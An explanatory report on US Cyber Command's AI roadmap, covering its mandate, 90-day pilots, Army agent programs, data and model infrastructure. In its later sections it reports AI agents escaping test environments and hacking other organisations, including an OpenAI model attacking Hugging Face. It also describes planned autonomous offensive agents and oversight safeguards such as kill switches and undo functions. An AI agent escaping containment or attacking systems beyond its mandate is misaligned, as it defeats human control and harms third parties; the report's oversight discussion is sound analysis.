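# US Cyber Command's AI Roadmap: Adopting, Scaling and Securing AI

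## What is the roadmap, and how much of it is public?

US Cyber Command's AI roadmap is a five-year plan for bringing artificial intelligence into American military cyber operations. Congress ordered it in December 2022, and the command and the Pentagon's chief information officer finished it by the end of September 2023. Neither appears to have published the document. Outsiders know about it from the law that required it, commanders' testimony, a short press release, budget documents and officials' remarks at conferences.

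Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks and conducts cyber operations against foreign adversaries. The Defense Department set it up in 2010 and made it a unified combatant command in 2018, giving it the same rank as the commands responsible for Europe and the Pacific. Its commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Officials call this the "dual hat". General Timothy Haugh held both posts from early 2024 until President Trump dismissed him in April 2025. Haugh (2024), in *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh*, defended the arrangement to senators, citing a study begun in 2022 that concluded two separate leaders would make protecting the country costlier and less decisive.

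The command's operational teams make up the Cyber Mission Force, and each of the armed services contributes people to it. A subordinate command, the Cyber National Mission Force, counters foreign hackers who threaten the country and houses the AI task force that carries out the roadmap.

### What Congress asked for

Congress ordered the roadmap in Section 1554 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023, the annual defense policy law. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022) gave the commander of Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer 270 days to jointly write a plan for "rapidly adopting and acquiring" AI systems and the data to support them. The law took effect on December 23, 2022, so the deadline was September 19, 2023. The two officials had to coordinate with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, its research and engineering chief, the director of the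 Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the director of the NSA, who is also the commander of Cyber Command.

Congress listed 13 elements that the plan had to contain. The first sets the scope of all the others. It calls for a ranked list of AI systems and data for cyber missions, and it names four purposes: protecting Pentagon systems with AI, using AI in "cyber effects operations" (roughly, operations that disrupt or damage an adversary's systems), finding and fixing weaknesses in the military's own AI, and defending against adversaries' AI-based attacks. Half of that list is about AI as a target or a weapon in someone else's hands. The other twelve elements fall into a few groups:

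- Elements 2 and 3 deal with execution. They call for a plan to develop, acquire, adopt and sustain the chosen systems, and for a division of roles among seven parties, among them the two authors, the NSA director and the secretaries of the military departments.
- Elements 4, 5 and 7 are an inventory of AI already in use or in prototype, of the skills and capabilities missing from the force, and of the long-term technology gaps that Pentagon researchers should work on.
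- Elements 6 and 8 concern learning. Operators' experience in wargames and experiments should reach the developers through a formal process, and a "maturity model" should describe in stages the capabilities the force wants, whatever technology ends up delivering them.
- Element 9 is an assessment, made with the Defense Intelligence Agency, of the threat from adversaries' AI over the next five years. It has to include a technical comparison of American and adversary efforts.
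- Elements 10 to 12 are a detailed schedule with milestones and costs, interim and final measures of adoption for every activity, and a list of any extra money, legal authority or policy the authors think they need.
- Element 13 leaves room for anything else the authors consider appropriate.

An outsider would need the schedule and the measures (elements 10 and 11) to check progress, but the command does not appear to have released either.

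Congress also required the two authors to give the congressional defense committees a classified briefing within 30 days of finishing. Section 1554 does not require a public version of the document, but it does not require the document to be classified either, so not publishing it was the Pentagon's choice.

### From the deadline to the press release

Haugh told senators that the roadmap was "finalized in September 2023". He did not give the day, so it is unclear whether the roadmap met its September 19 deadline, but it was at most 11 days late.

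The briefing to Congress seems to have been late. With the roadmap finished in September 2023, the briefing was due by the end of October. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, said at a hearing on April 9, 2025 that Congress had received it in early 2024 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). That would make it at least two months late, unless the Pentagon counted some later step as the roadmap's completion.

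In April 2024, the public learned what the roadmap was about. Haugh's statement to the Senate, dated April 10, included a few sentences on it. Later that month, he announced the AI task force at a Vanderbilt University conference, saying it would move the command "from opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption", as the trade publication DefenseScoop reported in *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. He used nearly the same words at an industry dinner, according to GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*, which says the task force was meant to speed up the roadmap.

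The task force was not entirely new. Lieutenant General William Hartman, who became acting commander after Haugh's dismissal, told the April 2025 hearing that the command had begun with a good plan "from a staff standpoint". The command then moved most of the task force's staff from headquarters to the Cyber National Mission Force, where they could run short trials of AI tools close to operations.

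An outline followed on September 10, 2024, when Michael Clark, the command's deputy director of plans and policy, presented it at a defense conference hosted by the software company C3 AI. Three days later, the command issued a press release, *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024). The release is a handful of paragraphs long, but it contains the only figures the command has given for the size of the whole plan: over 100 activities, in mission areas that include security, national defense and "contested logistics" (supplying forces while an enemy tries to stop it). The work was to proceed in phases, starting with over 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives.

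These numbers are hard to use because the command did not say whether the 100 activities include the pilots and initiatives, how an initiative differs from a pilot, or how many of the pilots were already running when the plan was written. Element 4 of the law required an inventory of existing AI work, so some of the 60 may well be older projects under a new heading. No list of the activities is public.

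The roadmap's five-year term gives only a rough end date. Counted from September 2023, it would end in September 2028, at the close of fiscal 2028, the fifth full fiscal year. Hartman described the roadmap as "a plan for the next 5 years", which would run to early 2029 if counted from the congressional briefing. Haugh and the command's press office both spoke of five years without naming the last one. The command expects its dedicated AI spending to drop from $124 million in fiscal 2028 to $50 million in fiscal 2029, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The drop could be a sign that the plan ends in 2028, though Breaking Defense reported no such connection.

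### The lines of effort, in the officials' own words

Military planners divide a plan into lines of effort, groups of related tasks that serve one objective. Haugh named three "main areas" for the roadmap in his Senate statement and gave a slightly different version for the task force at Vanderbilt. General Joshua Rudd, the present commander, repeated the areas two years later in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), changing little except the verbs. The September 2024 press release uses a different order. The table matches each wording to the closest of three themes.

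| Nearest theme | Haugh to the Senate, April 2024 | Haugh on the task force, April 2024 (DefenseScoop) | U.S. Cyber Command, September 2024 | Rudd, posted June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | "delivering AI capabilities for all cyberspace mission sets" | Delivering AI capabilities for operations by the Cyber Mission Force | AI in "all aspects of our operations"; over 60 pilots and 26 new initiatives to begin with | "deliver AI capabilities for all cyber mission sets" |
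| Scaling | "enabling AI adoption" | Enabling adoption by dealing with policy and standards | Solving problems of talent, infrastructure and policy; "scale operations" as an aim | "enable AI adoption" |
| Securing | "countering AI threats and exploiting emerging opportunities" | Countering AI threats | No direct counterpart; "security" appears as a mission area | "counter AI threats and seize emerging opportunities" |

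None of these texts uses adopting, scaling and securing as headings. The three words are shorthand, and they fit the roadmap only loosely in places. Scaling fits least well, because no official has made it a separate area. Haugh came closest when he said the roadmap lets the Pentagon "accelerate adoption and scale capabilities across the Joint Force", but he was describing the purpose of the whole plan. "Enabling adoption" covers the rules, standards, people and data needed to expand AI use beyond a successful trial. Haugh also put part of the security work there. He told the Vanderbilt audience that policy and standards would be critical for AI that is "responsible, ethical, assured and secure".

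Neither commander has explained the odd pairing of threats with "emerging opportunities." The public wording could mean that the same group watches what new AI makes possible for both sides, or that the opportunities include weaknesses in adversaries' AI that American operators could exploit.

More strikingly, the command's press release doesn't mention attacks against AI systems, although Congress had made protecting the military's own AI one of the plan's four purposes and Haugh had named AI threats as a main area five months earlier. The release has a good deal on partnerships, talent, "analytic superiority" and working with the NSA to advance computing and AI. Rudd's statement includes AI threats again, so the omission doesn't establish that the command had dropped the subject. A press release written around a talk at a software vendor's conference is poor evidence of a classified plan's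 priorities.

Budget documents divide the work differently again. For fiscal 2026, the command sorted AI applications into five technical categories, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*: software flaws and ways to exploit them; network protection, monitoring and mapping; modeling and prediction; personas and identities; and infrastructure and transport. For fiscal 2027, it promised measurable improvement in four areas, according to Breaking Defense: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; offensive operations; defensive operations; and "integrated foundational activities", which include model training, workforce development and AI assurance (testing and evidence to show that an AI system works as intended and resists attack).

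The fiscal 2027 list is more explicit than anything the command had released about the roadmap itself. Haugh's phrase "all cyberspace mission sets" includes offense without naming it, while the budget request has a heading for offense and describes AI that helps choose targets and plan missions. But both budget documents postdate the roadmap and describe what the command wanted money for in a given year, so they show its present priorities and only indirectly the contents of the 2023 roadmap.

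### Is there a newer roadmap?

The roadmap apparently has not been revised. In the statement that the command posted on June 5, 2026, Rudd still referred to "the DoW and USCYBERCOM-developed five-year AI Roadmap" and mentioned no revision. (DoW is the Department of War, a secondary name that the Defense Department has used since September 2025.) He said that "some of this work" proceeds under the roadmap, so the command evidently has AI projects outside it.

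Congress also treats the original plan as current. Section 1542 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires annual reports on the command's control of its own budget to review AI investments and whether they match the roadmap's milestones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Neither of the command's two chief AI officers has announced a new roadmap either. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first to hold the post, introduced himself in late 2025 with an AI-written LinkedIn message about adopting AI at scale and changing the command's culture, as Perez reported in *Cyber Command Taps Reid Novotny as New AI Chief*. He later discussed funding and infrastructure for switching between AI models in an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).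 Neither the message nor the interview mentioned a new plan. Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green replaced Novotny in September 2026. People who spoke to Matishak (2026) for *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* wanted Green to bring order to the command's scattered AI projects. That might eventually lead to a revised roadmap, but this is speculation.

Several other documents from the same period are easy to confuse with the roadmap. In the fall of 2025, the defense secretary approved CYBERCOM 2.0, an overhaul of how the military recruits, trains and keeps its cyber forces. Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, told the House Armed Services Committee about that approval and said the department was ready to carry out a separate AI Acceleration Strategy covering all its missions. She also said her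 office was drafting a cyber strategy and action plan for the whole department. At the start of September 2026, the cyber strategy seemed about to be published, and officials had previewed an emphasis on offensive operations, AI adoption and closer ties with industry, DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). That strategy could change what the roadmap is for, but it would not be a new edition of the roadmap.

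Congress also considered a second AI roadmap but seems never to have ordered it. On July 31, 2025, Senator Rounds introduced U.S. Congress' *S. 2606* (2025), a bill that would have required Cyber Command to write a roadmap for working with industry on AI-enabled cyber tools. This roadmap would have been narrower than the 2023 plan, which covers the military's whole effort to adopt AI for cyber operations. It would have set out the terms of cooperation with companies, including which contracts to use, how to get security clearances for industry partners, how to move a tool from development into operations, what infrastructure would cost, and whether the work needed a new center. The roadmap would have been due by August 1, 2026, and a first briefing by November 1, 2026, with yearly briefings until the end of 2030.

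The bill does not appear to have become law. The legislative tracking site congress.wiki showed no movement on it between its introduction and early December 2025. Bills like this often pass as part of the annual defense act instead, but the Congressional Research Service's section-by-section review of the fiscal 2026 act's cyber title described no industry roadmap. Its overview of the other titles was selective, so there is a small chance that the provision is elsewhere in the act.

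### Where secrecy begins

The April 2025 hearing gives the clearest view of what is public and what is secret. After the open session, Senator Tom Cotton sent Hartman 18 written questions, and the Senate Armed Services Committee printed the answers. Hartman referred ten questions entirely to a classified annex, answered four partly in public and partly in the annex, and answered only four fully in public.

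Three of the questions he referred entirely to the annex were central to the roadmap. Cotton asked which AI-enabled cyber capabilities were the most promising, and whether adversaries were using them against American infrastructure. He asked whether the command had changed its strategy and investments after the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that had startled Washington a few months earlier. He also asked how the Pentagon was keeping AI secure in its own systems and among its contractors. These questions correspond fairly closely to elements 1, 9 and 10 of Section 1554, which cover priorities, the threat and investments. A question about whether the command used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled command software, received the same reply.

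Hartman wrote only one public sentence about China's AI-enabled cyber capabilities, saying that AI is a pillar of the country's military modernization. He disclosed more about the workforce, writing that the command intended to give its people AI assistants starting in fiscal 2026 so that less experienced staff could contribute sooner. None of these tools had been fielded yet. He also wrote that current AI investment plans did not focus on administrative uses such as checking compliance with cybersecurity rules.

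Only part of the subject is classified. In the open session that same afternoon, Hartman volunteered that the command had built large language models into its offensive capabilities and into the kits its teams take on hunt forward missions. On these missions, teams search a partner country's networks for intruders at that country's invitation. Officials will say publicly that such tools exist, which part of the force has them and sometimes that a trial went well. They do not say publicly which tools work best, how well they work or how a rival's progress would change what the command does.

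The roadmap's timetable is also secret. Rounds asked Hartman what the command had done to speed up delivery of the "capabilities and milestones in this roadmap", so the senator, whose colleagues had received the briefing, assumed that the plan contains milestones. Hartman replied with a list of pilots and partnerships but did not name or date any milestones.

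## How is Cyber Command adopting AI for its operations?

Haugh contrasted "opportunistic" use of AI with "systematic adoption" but did not explain the difference. The command's later practice suggests what he meant. Use is opportunistic when a team happens to find a useful AI tool and starts using it. Under the systematic approach, one group looks for operational problems that AI might solve, tests tools for a fixed period and decides which ones the rest of the force should have.

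Cyber Command moved most of its AI task force's staff from headquarters to the Cyber National Mission Force. Hartman told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the command did so because it had decided early in 2024 that it could add most value by "operationalizing these capabilities". The command also hired more AI specialists. The Cyber National Mission Force was a sensible place for them because it has constant work on which to test tools. Its teams carried out more than two dozen hunt forward missions in 2025, according to Rudd. Developers who sit near those teams can quickly find out whether a tool helps against a real intruder, and Congress had asked for a formal route for that kind of feedback.

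Headquarters has since taken back part of the AI work. Hartman testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026) that the chief AI officer reported directly to the commander by January 2026. Rudd later described a general officer at headquarters who leads the command's AI work alongside the task force. Neither commander explained whether headquarters or the task force decides if a tool goes to the whole force.

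### A 90-day pilot, step by step

The task force's basic method is a trial lasting 90 days. No public document seems to describe the whole procedure, but the fiscal 2026 budget documents and officials' remarks together give its main steps:

1. **Need.** Each cycle addresses a specific operational challenge, Perez reported. The task force looks for a commercial or government-built tool that might meet it. To buy one, the command can use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, a contract-tracking company's summary of the budget line.
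2. **Trial.** The Cyber National Mission Force tries the tool in what the budget documents call "controlled testing in operational environments". Its people look for the tool's limitations, for trouble connecting it to existing systems and for practices that other units could copy.
3. **Laboratory testing.** The Cyber Immersion Laboratory, where the command develops and evaluates cyber capabilities, tests the tool.
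4. **Outside assessment.** Third parties assess how the tool performs in operations, according to the documents that DefenseScoop described.
5. **Decision.** If the tool works, the command expands its use. If it fails, or works but meets no real need, the task force turns to something else, Hartman said.

The order of the middle steps is uncertain. HigherGov's summary places the 90-day cycles inside the laboratory, but the passage Perez quoted places the testing in operational environments. The command may well do both, since testers can repeat an attack under the same conditions in a laboratory and see whether operators find the tool useful on a working network.

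The short cycle is attractive because the command spends three months on a bad idea instead of several years. Ninety days is enough to learn whether a tool installs properly and saves analysts time, but a trial that short is a poor test of whether the tool catches skilled foreign hackers, who may not attack during it. Testers would have to stage attacks themselves, and the result would depend on how realistic those were.

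The command does not appear to have published a pass mark for pilots, the names of the outside assessors, their findings, or the name of any pilot it ended. A method designed to produce quick failures should have produced some by now, and a list of them would be good evidence that step five involves a real decision.

### What the tools are for

Both DefenseScoop and Perez list five categories of AI application in the fiscal 2026 documents. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) lists six. Only the names of the categories are public, so the explanations here are plain readings of those names:

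- **Vulnerabilities and exploits:** finding flaws in software and working out how someone could take advantage of them. The same skill helps a defender to repair a system and an attacker to enter one.
- **Network security, monitoring and visualization:** watching traffic for signs of an intruder and drawing a usable picture of what is connected to what.
- **Modeling and predictive analytics:** estimating what an adversary might do next, or what an operation would probably cause.
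- **Persona and identity:** this could mean working out who is behind an online account, running accounts under assumed identities, or both.
- **Infrastructure and transport:** the servers that operations run on and the links that carry their data.
- **Permeability and agility across domains:** only the Congressional Research Service lists this one. "Domains" could refer to networks at different levels of classification, or to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so the category might be about moving data between networks or about combining cyber operations with other kinds.

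It is unclear why the lists differ. Two reporters might have worked from a document that left out the sixth category, or the command might have worded the list differently across its budget.

The fiscal 2027 documents describe the intended uses more concretely, and most are staff work that people already do by hand. On offense, Breaking Defense reported, AI is to help choose targets and plan missions, and to carry out "mission dependency analysis", which presumably means working out which systems a mission relies on. The stated aims are to shorten the targeting cycle and give commanders more options. On defense, AI is supposed to speed up the analysis of malicious software found on hunt forward missions and make teams' reports more uniform.

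### What officials say the tools have done

Hartman gave the fullest list of results in April 2025. Over the previous 12 months, the command had run pilots to protect the Pentagon network at its edge (where it meets outside networks), on network devices such as routers, and at endpoints such as laptops and servers. Hartman called the work "very successful" but gave no baseline, error rate or independent test result to support this, and none seems to have come out since.

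Hartman did not say how well the language models in hunt forward kits and offensive capabilities work. He wrote that the command was merging its hunt forward kit with the kit its teams use on the Pentagon network. A model that proves useful abroad might therefore reach defenders at home fairly easily.

Morgan Adamski, the command's executive director, was more specific at an industry event in 2025. Adamski said people who work manually will often say that analyzing particular traffic or code takes "hours, days, weeks", and that AI had allowed the command to do it in "minutes and hours", according to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring*. This is the closest thing to a baseline for the command's own tools, but it is imprecise. The first range is what people in the field tend to say, not a measurement of the command's analysts, and the two ranges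 overlap at "hours". Adamski gave no error rate and cited no independent test, so it is unclear whether the faster analysis misses more intruders.

Several of the tools come from Constellation, a joint project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Constellation is meant to get prototypes across what Rudd called the "valley of death", the gap between a successful research project and a product that troops use. The budget sets aside money for this last stage. Hartman said most of the capabilities coming from Constellation are based on AI.

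Adamski described one of the tools. The command places it at choke points in the Pentagon network, loads it with indicators of how known adversaries behave, and uses it to monitor traffic there. According to Adamski, it has identified malicious activity that the command had not seen before. That would be an important result if it happens often. However, there is no public count of these finds, comparison with older monitoring software, false-alarm rate or outside evaluation.

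The only published success rate is for Panoptic Junction, a tool that Army Cyber Command began as a pilot. It uses AI to check systems against security rules and to look for malware and other anomalies. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity and that the Army moved it to a 12-month production pilot. Adamski had earlier said that the pilot went so well that the command wanted to use the tool across the Pentagon network.

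The figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate and a description of the test. More than three million people use the Pentagon network every day. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day, and analysts could easily miss the real threats among them. Nothing public indicates how close Panoptic Junction's false-alarm rate is to that, or whether anyone outside the Army tested the system.

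### Did the AI assistants arrive?

When Hartman listed these successes, the command had not yet fielded the AI assistants it planned for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026). In his written answers, Hartman named three kinds of tool: copilots, which help a person with a task; "agentic assistants", which carry out several steps by themselves; and platforms for building software with little or no programming.

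In January 2026, Hartman told senators, "We are no longer piloting AI for learning." He said AI was speeding up threat detection, automating some defensive actions across large networks, improving planning and targeting, and reducing analysts' workload. He said these uses were "not experiments", but did not name a tool or mention the copilots.

Rudd's account five months later was more cautious. It described a growing series of pilots, "many of which" were affecting operations, so presumably some were not. The fiscal 2027 budget documents also list agentic systems among the technologies the command still has to integrate, along with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. The same documents list access to language models at several levels of classification as an item for funding.

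The clearest evidence that assistants arrived on time comes from Army Cyber Command. Its analysts were using two, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, by June 2026, according to *Speed as a Weapon*, an article on DVIDS, the military's media service. Two months later, the Army's cyber leaders said they had AI agents too, so Hartman's forecast came true for at least one component. There seems to be no equally clear public evidence for the Navy, Air Force and Marine components or for the Cyber National Mission Force.

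### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command supplies the Army's share of Cyber Command's forces, and its leaders have talked about AI agents far more openly than their superiors have. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* that the group builds and trains the agents and develops their "harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and limits what it can do.

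The task force trains each agent for a job that a human already holds. It started with a few roles, including data engineers and exploitation analysts. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the task force had "mapped out" agents for a complete Cyber Protection Team, the standard defensive unit of the Cyber Mission Force. The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network. Humans check their work and retrain them, and over time the task force lets them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. It has also begun sharing its tools with the organization that defends the whole Pentagon network.

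Eubank treats a new agent like a new recruit. The command restricts it tightly at first and loosens the restrictions as it improves. A governance board decides whether an agent may perform a given task without supervision. For now, "all work" has a human in the loop, Eubank said in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). In August, Eubank had said that humans answered for every risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose" to accept risk themselves, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

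"Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves each action in advance, watches the agent and steps in when necessary, or reviews its work afterwards. Ceder reported that the agent teams checked in with a human team daily and did not operate alone, which leaves open how many actions a person approves first. The difference matters a good deal because the system's main selling point is speed.

Eubank said that an agent could do in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months, which would make the agent roughly 90 times faster in calendar time. But Eubank did not describe the task or how anyone checked the result, and there is no public error rate or independent test. Eubank also said that no agent has "strayed", which is difficult to assess because the command has not published the limits it set.

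Cyber operations are moving toward less human supervision of AI. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that after an April exercise with technology companies, Eubank said AI was "not just about augmenting the human", and participants discussed which processes they could eventually automate completely. The Army planned 30- to 90-day trials of new tools, much like Cyber Command's.

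Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, shows what the service thinks it needs before it can give agents more freedom. The project is meant to produce agents that read data from network sensors and respond to attacks, at first together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said in Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The Army's requirements include:

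- a complete, automatic record of every action;
- adjustable confidence thresholds that determine which responses the system may make;
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds;
- an "undo" function that reverses the commands agents have sent to the Army's security software.

More than 100 companies or teams submitted proposals. The Army cut these to ten and then two, and planned to announce the winners in mid-October 2026. The Army's requirements are sensible, but testing will have to show whether the winning systems meet them.

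### Civilian targets and human control

In offensive operations, an AI system that misidentifies a target could disrupt a hospital or a power company, because military and civilian computers often share networks, suppliers and software. Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, responded to this concern in April 2026 by pointing to existing rules. Novotny told Axios that operators who trained a model to hack "an entire country" would know beforehand about the country's hospitals and schools, and would then verify that the model did as instructed.

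Novotny is right that the military does not need a new law to put hospitals off limits. The law of armed conflict already requires commanders to direct attacks at military objectives and take precautions to spare civilians, whatever weapon they use. The weak point is verification, because even when a country is known to have hospitals, a model may fail to recognize a hospital's server, perhaps on rented equipment that also hosts something military. The command has not published how it tests for this or what error rate it would accept.

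Novotny also said the command was testing different degrees of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". That still allows many arrangements in which a person supervises a tool without approving each step.

Army Cyber Command appears to want to go quite far along that range. It is planning a mainly offensive program called ECHOTRIBBLE, according to contractor documents obtained by Biddle (2026) in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The documents describe agents that would "autonomously navigate" an adversary's systems and neutralize targets, temporarily or permanently. The program is at an early stage, so it does not show that Novotny's assurance has been broken. But the Army itself uses the word "autonomously", and it is hard to see how a person could approve every step such an agent takes.

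David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Krueger's views on AI are well outside the military mainstream, but Army officials also take this risk seriously. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations, and one Army official called an OpenAI model's attack on the machine-learning company Hugging Face a "reality check", Lawrence reported.

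Project Griffin's safeguards would apply only partly to offensive operations. An undo function works because the Army controls the security software that its agents command. The Army would have no such control on an adversary's network, and it might not be able to restore what an agent had deleted or find out what else had failed as a result. Pugh acknowledged that autonomous agents in cyberspace raise policy and legal questions at different levels, but argued that the Army would be at a disadvantage if it left the technology to its adversaries.

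## How does the command plan to scale AI across the force?

By September 2026, Cyber Command had AI projects throughout its organization but no obvious center for them. "It's everywhere. Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," a command official told Matishak. Former military leaders and people in industry had told Axios something similar that spring, and said the command's bigger problem was how quickly it could put AI models to use.

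### Why a good pilot stays where it is

Suppose a team runs a successful 90-day pilot of a tool that summarizes suspicious network traffic. The team's developers cleaned up the logs by hand before feeding them to the tool, which had security approval only for the one network it ran on. Some team members knew how to catch the model's mistakes, and pilot money paid for the licenses.

A second team that wants the tool may keep its logs in another format, work on a network with a different classification, and have no one trained to use the tool and no money to pay for it. The command therefore has to supply data, computing, people and money separately from the tool.

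The armed services recruit and equip the teams that the command directs, which complicates scaling AI. Congress has reduced the problem by giving the command direct control of part of the defense budget, now nearly $4 billion a year. Rudd told senators that this control let the command develop and field new capabilities faster.

### Common standards for data

The AI project in the command's fiscal 2026 budget aimed first to develop "core data standards" and then to curate and tag the data the command collects so that AI tools can use them, DefenseScoop reported. A data standard specifies what each record must contain and in what form. Curating means selecting, cleaning and maintaining the records. Tagging means labeling them with details such as the network a record came from, its classification and whether an analyst confirmed that the activity was hostile.

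Small differences in data format can ruin an analysis. If one team logs events in Washington time and another in Universal Time, their timestamps for the same moment will differ by four or five hours. A tool looking for an intruder who moves between the two networks within minutes could miss the connection or put the events in the wrong order. Labels matter as much as format, because developers need confirmed examples of hostile and harmless activity to train a detector and measure its false alarms.

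Hunt forward missions make the problem worse. The command's teams have deployed more than a hundred times in recent years to over 30 countries, according to Rudd. Each host has set up its network differently, so without a common format, analysts would have to prepare each mission's data before a model could compare it with data from the previous mission. Some hosts may also limit how the Americans can use the data afterwards, and a tag could record those limits.

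It is hard to tell how far this work has come. The fiscal 2027 request still includes money for "identifying, accessing, and storing mission critical datasets", according to Breaking Defense, so the command does not seem to have finished finding and gathering its own data. Some of the data work belongs to a different budget project, which HigherGov says pays for commercial data tools, information on known software flaws and trials of AI-based services, and the two projects will share a standard only if someone requires it.

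### The shared architecture

Any AI tool that spreads across the force will probably have to work with the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a suite of systems that teams use to carry out cyber missions. The services manage its separate parts. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on science and technology, has criticized the architecture's slow acquisition. This is a serious problem for a command that tests tools in 90 days, because a tool that finishes its pilot quickly must still wait if the systems around it take years to change.

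Rudd gave senators a more favorable account in 2026, saying that common standards among the architecture's parts had made it easier to connect them, build tools and move data. The statement contained no figures. The Pentagon was also working to give the command "milestone decision authority" over the services' programs, the power to decide whether a program may move from one stage to the next, such as from development to production. As of spring 2026, the command was responsible for making the parts fit together but did not yet have that authority.

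### Computing for models and agents

The fiscal 2027 request includes access to large language models at several levels of classification. The military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks, and a model on the unclassified network can't access top-secret reports. The command therefore needs an approved installation with enough computing power at each level. It also has to keep each installation updated, and operators on a top-secret network could easily end up with an older model than the public can use.

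Three other items in the request are less familiar. The first is "machine learning operations services", the routine maintenance of models in use. Staff track which version runs where, test new versions before release, watch for falling accuracy and return to the old version if the new one fails. Cyber defenders need this more than most users because foreign hackers change their methods, so a detector trained on last year's attacks can become less accurate even if nobody changes it.

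The command also wants to use retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides a collection of documents into passages and builds a searchable index. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the language model with the question. The analyst can then use a report that arrived this morning without anyone retraining the model, and can check the answer against the passages. The method fails when the search misses the right document. It also needs strict access controls, or the model could reveal a report to someone not cleared to read it.

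The last item is agent frameworks, software that lets a model work through a task in steps by choosing a tool, running it and using the result to decide what to do next. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington already builds such software for its own agents. A common framework could save the other components from repeating this work and would give the command one place to set limits on what agents may do.

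### Switching between vendors' models

Novotny wanted the command's infrastructure to work with any company's models, and even with models from other countries. Operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique", Novotny told Axios in April 2026, so the command had to build the ability to switch, with "no politics". (The security of such models is a separate problem.)

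Operators' software sends each request to a common interface, which passes it to whichever model the command has chosen. To change models, engineers replace the connection behind the interface without changing the operators' software.

Switching models is harder in practice, because developers adjust instructions, tools and safeguards to how a particular model behaves, and another model may respond differently to the same request. The command would have to repeat its tests after every change and get each model approved on each network. The design still has a clear advantage, since a command that has already tested two models can drop one quickly.

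The command had good political reason to want this. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, and the White House was still negotiating over it. The NSA had access, according to Axios, but the civilian agency that protects federal networks did not. OpenAI was offering governments a competing model. At the start of May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX but not Anthropic, the Washington Examiner reported in *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

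Novotny said operators were "very well set" for what they needed at the time, but only a few weeks later Rudd set up a new group to work on access to advanced models.

### Models on top-secret networks

In May 2026, Politico reported that about two weeks earlier Rudd had sent an internal email announcing a task force to speed up the use of powerful commercial models on highly classified Pentagon and NSA networks. Politico relied on three people familiar with the effort, according to The Decoder's summary, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The group is separate from the AI task force that carries out the roadmap. It spans Cyber Command and the NSA. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

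The task force was to examine how companies' models could run safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. Politico, as quoted by Gizmodo, also described a much wider aim of studying safe deployment "in all aspects of [the Pentagon's] missions". The immediate cause was the arrival of models such as Mythos that can find software flaws faster than the best human hackers.

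A joint group makes sense because Rudd runs both organizations and they already work closely together. Haugh proposed much the same thing in 2024, telling an industry audience that the two would look at sharing computing resources "to really allow us to scale", according to GovCIO Media. Neither organization seems to have announced what the 2026 task force has found or which models it has installed.

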